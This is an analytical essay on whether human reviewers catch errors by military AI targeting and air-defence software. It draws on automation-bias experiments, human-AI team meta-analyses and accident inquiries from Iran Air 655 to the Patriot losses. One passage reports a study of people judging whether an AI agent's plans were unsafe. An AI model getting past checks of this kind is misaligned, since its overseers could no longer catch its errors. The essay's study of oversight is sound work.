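The study was small enough to miss effects that would matter in war. The 81 trainees made 972 decisions, or 324 each with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels if the split was even. If the trainees were right about 80 percent of the time, chance alone could produce a difference of about six percentage points between any two of these conditions. So wrong labels could have caused five extra mistakes per hundred decisions without the study detecting them.

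The labels also added little to what the trainees could already see. A gunner who can see that a man is holding a camera doesn't need software to identify the camera. The result applies fairly well to labels on clear images, but it provides little evidence about how gunners would respond to alerts for things they had overlooked.

### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied officers further along in their careers. In October 2023 he surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once. The researcher varies the features at random, so he can estimate how much each one affects the answers.

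The officers trusted AI more when it was used for purposes other than killing, was more precise and left people some control. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Regulation, particularly international oversight, also increased their trust. Rank made only a limited difference.

Lushenko argues that this contradicts the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines. It does show that the officers' stated views are discriminating, but they had no recommendation to accept or refuse. They could sincerely hold these views and still defer when a machine gives them a recommendation.

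The questions also concerned advice to leaders on whether and how to use force abroad. Lushenko thinks the attitudes probably carry over to battlefield decisions, partly because a study of senior British officers found that similar factors mattered to them at every level of war. That is plausible for attitudes. He also acknowledges that people may express trust because of how it looks to others, and that the pressure to do so is probably strong in the military, where commanders set the culture. Officers at a war college may therefore have given answers they knew would sound responsible.

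### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they put people in different situations and measured different things.

| Experiment | What participants could check | Was the advice sometimes wrong? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Shape of the aircraft, with parts hidden | Yes, about half the time | Changes of answer after advice |
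| *Black Box Warfare* | Intelligence on a target, in more or less detail | Not stated in the abstract | Approval of strikes |
| Dobos and colleagues | The person on the video | Yes, in some clips | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Lushenko | Nothing, since there was no target to judge | No advice given | Stated trust |

Whether people could check the information themselves explains much of these results. The Australian trainees could see the person and apparently ignored the labels. The Israeli participants couldn't see whether the intelligence was true, so they had more reason to care where it came from. Once they had more detail, they stopped distinguishing between human and machine sources. The aircraft survey supports this explanation only weakly. In the harder rounds, which hid an important feature, people switched just 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice. An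 officer who receives a risk score based on phone records is more like the Israeli participants than the Australian trainees, but may have less detail than either group.

When people see the advice also matters. In both aircraft studies, people committed to an answer before they saw it. To follow advice that contradicted their answer, they had to admit a mistake, and some may have kept their first answer for that reason alone. An officer working down a ranked list, however, sees the software's suggestion first and may never form an independent view. A simple precaution would be to hide the score until the officer has looked at the evidence and written down a judgment, though this would slow the process and remove some of the software's benefit.

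People seem to trust machines less when the stakes are higher, as the Israeli result on collateral damage suggests. But this algorithm aversion doesn't always protect civilians. In a planned strike, refusing the machine's proposal usually postpones an attack. In air defence, if an operator distrusts software that identifies an aircraft as friendly, shooting it down may seem the cautious choice.

Time pressure may instead make people more likely to follow machine advice. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), a student-newspaper column, describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of following a faulty AI. None of the military experiments isolated the effect of time pressure on approving a strike. The aircraft surveys used limits of ten and seven seconds, but the rounds also differed in how much of the aircraft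 people could see.

People's experience of a machine's errors probably also affects whether they follow its advice. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People have good reason to stop checking an adviser that has been right for weeks. Participants in the experiments spent only a few minutes with each adviser, which was too short to build that kind of trust. The Australian trainees could also see that some labels were wrong, which would have taught them to ignore the rest.

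Both aircraft studies also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. The other kind is failing to act because the software gave no alert. In targeting, this would include overlooking a family in a building because the software hadn't marked anyone there. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design couldn't measure this second kind.

### Ten rounds and a night shift

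No survey experiment reproduces the conditions under which officers review targets in a war. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, whereas an officer in a war may review targets for hours, day after day, on little sleep. Attention can fail gradually under those conditions, and someone who questioned the first ten names carefully may not do the same for the two-hundredth.

A short test also can't reproduce rare mistakes. If software gave wrong advice once in 50 cases, about four out of five people who did ten rounds would never see an error. Researchers therefore make the advice wrong much more often, which gives them enough errors to study but makes the test unlike the situation they want to understand. Choosing between two answers when the adviser is wrong half the time is a different task from finding one bad name in a list of 50.

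The experiments also leave out command pressure. Survey participants can reject a target without consequence, but an officer who keeps rejecting targets may have to explain the delay to a commander who wants more attacks, while colleagues approve theirs. Kahn and colleagues note that an army's own procedures could require its people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the senior officers who wrote the procedures would be at fault. An officer under these pressures could be as sceptical as the cadets and still approve the list. The Israeli experiment can't refute press reports of officers in Gaza approving targets in about 20 seconds, because people who distrust a machine when researchers ask them about one strike may still follow it when they have hundreds to get through.

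Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams as a next step. A useful experiment here would need to run over several full shifts, with officers, lawyers and analysts in their normal roles. Most of the targets on the list should be sound, with a few known mistakes planted among them, some made by software and some by human analysts. The researchers could then count how many mistaken targets the team approved, how many sound ones it rejected, and whether either number changed from the first shift to the last.

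## When a human check catches machine errors

The value of a review depends on how many wrong recommendations the reviewer stops and how many sound ones. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer has information that the system lacks, such as a patrol's report from the street. He stops 90 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the sound ones. He approves 820, of which 10 are wrong. Another reviewer sees only the database that the system used. If it lists a clinic as a depot, the clinic looks like a depot to her too, so she is no more likely to stop a wrong recommendation than a sound one. She stops 10 percent of each and approves 900, of which 90 are wrong.

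| | No reviewer | Reviewer with the patrol's report | Reviewer with the same database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets approved | 1,000 | 820 | 900 |
| Wrong targets among them | 100 (10%) | 10 (1.2%) | 90 (10%) |
| Sound targets rejected | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 820 |

The reviewer with the database had the authority to refuse targets and refused a hundred of them. But her choices were no better than random, so an approved target is exactly as likely to be wrong as it was before her review.

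More generally, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, w the share of wrong ones that the reviewer stops, and r the share of sound ones that the reviewer stops. The error rate among approved targets is then

e(1 − w) / [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − r)],

which is lower than e only if w is greater than r. A person's presence does nothing to make w greater than r. What usually does is information that goes wrong in different places from the system's. It also has to be informative, since a coin toss is perfectly independent and no use at all. A careful reviewer without a new source can still catch some mistakes, such as coordinates that lie in the sea. But if the record itself is out of date, as at Minab, looking it up again only confirms the error.

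People can also mistake one source for two. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues treated the software's prediction as if it were independent of their own information. An officer who reads a man's phone records and then sees a high risk score calculated from them could make the same mistake.

The reviewer with the patrol's report prevents 90 wrongful attacks but loses 90 sound targets, so the number of correct decisions is the same as with no reviewer (bottom row of the table). A study that measured only accuracy would find no benefit from his review.

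### What people add on average

Most of the evidence comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people alone, software alone and the two together, using Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (plausible range 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

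That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the software, the two together beat either alone by 0.46. When the software was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the software's alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time, software 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent, software 73, and the two together 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software.

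In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, the software advised and a person made the final decision, as with decision-support software in targeting. Soldiers outperformed Maven at identifying tanks in clear images, so a soldier who checks the software's boxes on such an image may be in the same position as the people looking at birds. The analysis applies much less to risk scores, because it left out tasks that people can't do alone, and no officer could sift a city's phone records by hand.

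An update by the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, finds the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better performer by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The overall loss had seemed to be disappearing, because the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no clear effect in either direction, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. The update's exact figures may change, since AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and software handled different parts of the task. That is only an association, but it fits the example of the patrol's report, where the person contributes something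 other than a second opinion on the same data.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out mathematically when combining a person with software improves accuracy. Their definitions imply that, if any answer the person and the software agree on becomes the final decision, the combination is more accurate than the software alone only when the person overturns more of its wrong answers than of its right ones. In seven medical case studies, they describe a "dominance trap", in which the software's much better performance discourages people from correcting it. The combination can still be more accurate than either alone despite some automation bias, provided the person and the software tend to make different mistakes.

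Showing people the software's advice can make their mistakes more like the software's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three unaided people were right 62.5 percent of the time and a language model 65.3 percent, but often on different items. When people saw the model's best three answers, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent. But on the items the model had got wrong, which are the ones a human check is meant to correct, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause.

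### When errors are rare

Better software can make a reviewer's job harder. When 100 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewer with the patrol's report stopped one sound target for every wrong one. Suppose only one in 1,000 is now wrong, and he judges targets as well as before. He then stops about 111 sound targets for every wrong one. He and his commander will notice that his objections are nearly always mistaken. It would be natural for him to object less often, which would make him more likely to miss the rare error.

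This fits the finding, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, that consistently accurate automation leads to more automation-bias errors. First impressions may add to the bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one of these studies, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more mistakes.

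Experience offers some protection. In a study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong advice from the software cut accuracy from about 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. Romeo and Conti searched for studies of automation bias, so their review is a poor guide to how common the bias is. A study of 124 police officers found no automation bias. The officers instead tended to accept advice that agreed with what they already thought. This weakens a human check in a different way, because an officer who already suspects a man has little reason to question software that flags him.

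Like the military experiments, these studies reveal little about rare errors. In a study of doctors reading heart traces, for example, half of the automated diagnoses in one experimental condition were wrong.

### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help a person verify the answer. Its example is software that reports whether a maze has a way out. People given only a "yes" have to trust the software or solve the maze themselves, but if the software draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it goes through a wall.

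Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the software's answer. In all five where it did, people and software together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three the gain also appeared without explanations. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, so a new test might show a less consistent pattern.

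The effort of checking also matters. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports maze experiments with 731 people. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers in hard mazes, where checking a route was much easier than finding one, but not in easy mazes. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

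A satellite picture taken that morning, with the vehicles and antennas marked, can help an officer check whether the machine has identified a target correctly. A list of what raised a man's risk score doesn't, because an officer can confirm every item and still not know whether the man is a fighter. Even a good picture can't prove that nobody is in a building's cellar, though it may prove that people are in the building.

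Explanations that people can't check often make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people got 37.0 percent of questions right on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after reading its explanation, although their confidence rose. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the software more, mostly when it was wrong.

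An explanation can improve accuracy while making wrongful attacks more common. Suppose a reviewer approves 720 of 900 sound targets and 50 of 100 wrong ones, which makes 770 correct decisions. If persuasive explanations raise his approvals to 810 sound targets and 60 wrong ones, he makes 850 correct decisions but approves ten more wrongful attacks. Something similar may explain the results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which explanations improved people's use of advice by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. It may also explain why the update by Vaccaro and colleagues links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, since people can improve just by trusting the software more if it is more accurate than they are.

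### What the system leaves out

A reviewer can reject a target on the list but can't consider an option that the system never displayed. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several buildings and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the "triage trap", the commander sees only one building because the system has already removed the rival interpretations. For the headquarters in Tripoli, software might offer three ways to bomb the building at night. The officer could reject all three, but the screen would not show the option of jamming the building's radios.

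*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* classes it as a weak form of the bias when a system raises no alert and people accept this without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. If the software has filtered that evidence out of everything an officer can open, even a diligent officer will miss it, so being more sceptical may not help.

Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, saw a mild version of this problem in an exercise. An AI system was monitoring hotel cameras for a man, who left by a side door with his head lowered, in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted better matches elsewhere. An analyst found him by rewinding the footage and noticing his uneven walk, but only after another sensor had suggested that he was gone. The analyst could catch the error because the footage still existed and the other sensor had given a reason to check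 it.

In other settings, too, omissions seem harder to notice. Romeo and Conti describe experiments in which people had more trouble noticing when software missed an object than when it raised a false alarm. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93 errors, and the seven they missed were all deletions.

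Talbert wants military doctrine to require that systems show competing interpretations, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty. This would give the officer a choice, but the experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that people may not use it. Participants saw the model's three candidate answers in random order. When the model's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, participants who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on one set of questions and 16 percent on another.

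An army could also check a random sample of the objects the software discarded. If the software discards 19,000 objects and analysts find that it should have shown them four of the 200 they check, it has probably wrongly discarded about 380 in total. Checking the sample takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes per object. The army can then estimate how many objects it is missing and has a reason to change the filter, but it recovers only four of the 380.

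### Remedies and the time they take

Most safeguards use up some of the time that the software was meant to save. If a proper assessment takes ten minutes, 1,000 recommendations take 167 hours, which would occupy about 21 officers for an eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one officer could finish in under six hours.

**Answering before seeing the advice** best protects the reviewer's independence, but it takes the full 167 hours because the officer has to assess every target from the evidence. Romeo and Conti describe a study in which people who saw the AI's suggestion first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, radiologists and cardiologists who saw the AI's reading first were more accurate overall but also more influenced by wrong advice, while those who answered first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes. Talbert proposes a quicker version that shows the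 recommendation but hides its confidence score until the analyst records a judgment, though this removes only part of the AI's influence.

Other measures that force people to think, such as making them wait for the advice, have a similar drawback. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment these measures made people accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so both w and r in the formula went up.

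One remedy is to show the source and age of the data. An officer can read a date in seconds, but may need hours to get a new picture if the record is eight years old. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In an experiment on hiring, people checked less when a dashboard reduced each candidate to a single score, though their decisions were no worse. However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people corrected less of the wrong advice when the system broke its advice down. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that displays explaining an AI's workings add complexity that can compromise control. A short line giving the source, the date and the number of separate reports would probably be more useful than a full dashboard.

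**Planting test cases.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, recommends giving reviewers known faults and tracking how many they catch. It also suggests comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong, since someone who never overrides a fallible machine isn't really reviewing. The paper proposes these checks but doesn't report a trial of them. Regular test cases would also make errors seem less rare to reviewers. Twenty test cases per 1,000 targets would add a little over three hours of review. A reviewer who caught 18 of the 20 could have a true catch rate from about 68 to 99 percent, so the army would need several rounds to learn much. It would also need a foolproof way to keep a planted target from reaching a pilot.

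**Adding a second reviewer.** Suppose an equally good reviewer with yet another source checks the 820 targets that the reviewer with the patrol's report approved. This leaves 730 targets, one of them wrong, but takes another 137 hours and rejects 81 sound targets. If the new reviewer reads the same patrol report, all ten wrong targets may well get through again. AI reviewers that make different mistakes can also catch more errors together. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), several models together caught 83.3 percent of planted errors, against 71.6 percent for the best single model. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of two models, so adding a person may help more than adding another model. Talbert also proposes that the person who authorises a target should not be the one who found it, but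 acknowledges that this strains small units.

**Limiting cases per hour.** A limit of six cases an hour would give a reviewer ten minutes for each. Romeo and Conti report an experiment with 40 people in which less time to decide made the AI's suggestion more influential, though the effect was weaker for spatial reasoning. That supports giving reviewers more time, but the experiment didn't test a limit kept up over a whole shift. Extra time also does little for a reviewer who has only the system's own database, because if an entry is wrongly labelled "depot", she has nothing else to check it against.

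Reminding officers that they are responsible for the decision takes almost no time. But in the hiring experiment, emphasising responsibility made no significant difference to how thoroughly people checked the software's advice, whereas telling them the software could be wrong made them check more.

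## Accident investigations, from Iran Air 655 to the Patriot losses

Accident investigators work backwards from the deaths, often with both the machine's recordings and the operators' testimony. Their inquiries can therefore be used to test the claim that software is easier to inspect and correct than people. Many of the most useful inquiries concern air defence, because its radar systems can store what they detect.

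### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced air-defence system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team had tapes that recorded the airliner's position second by second and the buttons the operators pressed.

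The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. An operator queried the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with a code. He saw a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used, and he announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The operator had left his equipment querying the area around the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground. Somebody labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain, William Rogers. Those screens couldn't show altitude.

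The aircraft kept approaching and didn't answer warnings. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, another operator began reporting, eventually in a shout, that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. The tapes show that the airliner had climbed steadily since take-off.

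The console in front of Rogers's adviser on air threats showed Iran Air 655 climbing. He told investigators that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the crew believed one another and overlooked correct data.

Some of the crew also misremembered the plane's altitude. The ship reported that day that it had shot down an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet, and several men later recalled a similar altitude, but the missiles hit at 13,500 feet. Fogarty's team traced one man's figure to a reading 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, the official account might still have been that the plane was descending when it was hit.

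The tapes did not show why anyone reported a descent. Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, and the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. It also considered whether the operator had read out distances that others heard as altitudes. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives a more mundane explanation, a reused track number. The airliner was first numbered 4474. Aegis then renumbered it 4131 to match another ship's track and gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he received accurate information about the jet.

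Some of Fogarty's findings fit Cox's account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator briefly selected track 4474, a number by then assigned to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The ship's report gave the supposed F-14's speed as 445 knots, while the airliner was doing about 380. If Cox is right, the software helped cause the confusion, although the inquiry concluded that Aegis had functioned as designed. Both could be true, because the design allowed a track number to be reassigned to another aircraft during an emergency.

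Senior officers who had the same tapes also disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of it may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that it was decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. However, Aegis could not identify aircraft types, so nobody can be sure that a fully automatic ship would not have fired.

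Cox writes that the Navy initially withheld from the public the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters and later admitted that this was wrong.

### The Patriot losses

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both people aboard. The crew's display had shown the aircraft with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and it seemed to be coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They queried its transponder, got no answer and fired.

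US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). One was that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many types available worldwide, were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery hadn't loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified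 the aircraft as its path changed.

Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed Nathan White, an American pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the system had misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. He might therefore have died even if engineers had immediately tightened the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. In a third incident, described in Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar.

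The Army had good reason to expect such errors. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, writes that the system had misclassified aircraft in a series of tests. Software upgrades and training did not fully fix this, and some users still believed that the system couldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted transponder system had also performed poorly in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

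Hawley traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024), which emphasizes procurement, compares the Vincennes, the Patriot losses and two other cases. It argues that senior officials' and contractors' choices about software development were central to the risk in each, though human error also played a part. On either account, retraining the two crews would have left most of the problem unsolved.

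### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation. For three days it denied shooting down the airliner. In 2021 its civil aviation authority reported that the unit had moved its launcher without realigning it, so the display showed the airliner approaching from a direction that was off by more than 100 degrees. The operator believed he had detected a hostile target, could not reach his command centre and fired without permission.

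If this is accurate, the display worked correctly but from a false starting point. Outsiders have had to rely largely on Iran's word, because Iran controlled the launcher's records and the witnesses. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, called the report incomplete.

### Two errors without automated target selection

Fogarty had written in 1988 that visual identification was the only positive means of distinguishing friendly or commercial aircraft from hostile ones. Six years later, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq flew past two helicopters to look at them and identified them as Iraqi Hinds. They were American Black Hawks carrying allied officers and Kurdish personnel. The pilots shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. An electronic check had also failed because the helicopters were using the wrong transponder code for the area. A controller on an American radar plane had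 cleared the helicopters to enter, but the controller on the same plane talking to the fighters didn't know this. According to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), one government investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, an American drone team followed a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. The team believed the driver was preparing another bombing. He was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and the suspicious containers in his car probably held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". The military admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike, when the New York Times had already published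 its own reconstruction.

The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. His review found that the drone's video showed a child two minutes before launch, though he said the child was easy to miss in real time. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's interpretation.

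### Recordings, memories and repairs

Flight 752 is missing from this comparison because outsiders could not check the Iranian account properly.

| Case | Records and testimony | Repair | Did a similar error recur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Tapes contradicted the crew on altitude and transponder code | Recommendations within 25 days | An Aegis cruiser shot down an American fighter in 2024 |
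| Patriot losses | Crew saw a false symbol; some causes remained uncertain | British changes under way after 14 months; Patriot software still awaiting a test after more than two years | Yes, within two weeks |
| Black Hawks | Investigators could list errors but not replay what the pilots saw | Corrective orders within months | Failed transponder checks and poor coordination contributed again in 2003 |
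| Kabul | Video contradicted the team's reading of it | Recommendations in about two months | Unclear from public records |

The Vincennes inquiry is the best support for the claim about inspection, because the tapes proved that the crew's sincere account was wrong. But much of this advantage comes from recording, which an army can also do when people choose the target. Said's team could replay the video of Ahmadi's car just as Fogarty's could replay the radar track. Aegis did not decide to fire on the airliner, and its tapes mainly helped expose people's mistakes.

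Patriot investigators also had the rule that produced the classification. They could compare the Tornado's flight path with the written criteria, see why it matched and judge that a delay would probably have changed the result. Nobody could examine the F-15 pilots' recognition of helicopters in this way. Even so, the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and the British board had to infer that the transponder's power had failed.

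These cases give much less support to the idea that software can be corrected quickly. The Army knew before the war that Patriot misclassified aircraft. In late summer 2005, more than two years after the losses, Hawley's group was still preparing to take part in a test of new software meant to address many of the problems. The Army could have ordered crews the same night to confirm each suspected anti-radiation missile with headquarters, although this would have exposed the batteries to real missiles and relied on weak radio links.

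Human errors were no easier to correct permanently than technical faults. Fogarty recommended studying how stress affects crews, putting altitude on the large screens and including simulated airliners in missile drills. Yet the confirmation bias that Said identified in 2021 closely resembles the scenario fulfilment of 1988. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both crew members survived. This shows that better equipment and 36 years of lessons had not removed the danger of misidentification, but it doesn't show that the earlier repairs failed, because the two Aegis incidents may have had different causes.

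Officers can face a court martial, but these cases rarely ended in punishment. Crist issued a letter of censure to the Vincennes's air-threat adviser, but the Secretary of Defense withdrew it. Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike. One officer from the radar plane stood trial over the Black Hawk shootdown, and the court acquitted him. Some of these decisions may have been fair to the individuals, but they make it harder to rely on the threat of punishment as a safeguard.

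### A smaller role for people

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined failures including Iran Air 655, Flight 752 and the Patriot losses. They argue that as militaries gave machines more tasks, operators went from controlling the systems to supervising them, which left people with jobs that were small but impossibly complex. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and Bode and Watts think this practice has made a reduced human role seem normal, without governments openly agreeing to it, and undercuts diplomats trying to write a stronger standard into law.

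They propose three conditions for control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. They must also understand the situation around them and be able to question the system's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three, since the Army had not trained them to spot false alarms, their communications were poor, and they had learned in training to trust the system. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense (2017), wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

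The Vincennes case fits the thesis less well. The crew had correct data on their consoles and made the decision themselves, and they would have done better to trust the machine's altitude reading. The case still supports Bode and Watts's point that speed and pressure can leave people unable to deliberate, even when they are formally in charge.

It is also debatable whether a reduced human role has become a norm. After the Patriot losses, both Hawley's group and the Defense Science Board called for more human control, which suggests that influential people in the American military establishment did not accept the reduced role. Bode and Watts reply that such criticism has changed some operating practices but has not led militaries to ask whether they should keep adding automation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, observes that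 organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. If so, a small human role is partly a choice that militaries could reverse.

The main reply to Bode and Watts is that these systems save lives by reacting faster than a person could. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written by a former Navy fighter pilot, points out that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act, and often can't respond in time to incoming rockets. In 2003 Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

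This is a good argument for automatic fire against a salvo of missiles, but a weak defence of shooting down the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had a minute and would probably have learned more by waiting. During those 30 days the coalition flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that the Patriots engaged. The Board concluded that a largely automatic procedure designed for heavy missile attacks was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. A force could keep the automatic setting for mass attacks, but somebody would have to recognise when one had begun.

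The Vincennes case gives reason to doubt that sensors can easily tell targets apart in the sky, as even some opponents of autonomous weapons believe. Ramos (2026) takes this view in *We Shot the Wrong People*, although he argues from his experience as a Ranger platoon leader that machines can't replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. He had authorised fire that wounded two of his own men after his snipers, his machine-gun team and radio intercepts all pointed to the enemy. The Vincennes was operating under commercial air routes that crossed at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. Radar can detect an aircraft against an empty sky quite easily, but that doesn't establish who is flying it or why.

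### Failures without a denominator

Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. That 18 percent rate matters to a commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot that is about to fire. A pilot planning a flight would care more about the rate per sortie, which was about one in 20,000 (two losses in 41,000 sorties). The Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny chance of error per observation could produce several deaths.

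The successes are also too few to support a firm conclusion. If each interception were independent, nine successes out of nine would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28 percent. The inquiries cannot show how many friendly aircraft the software correctly cleared when a tired crew would have fired, or how many times a suspicious operator stopped the software from making a mistake, and comparing people with machines would require both counts.

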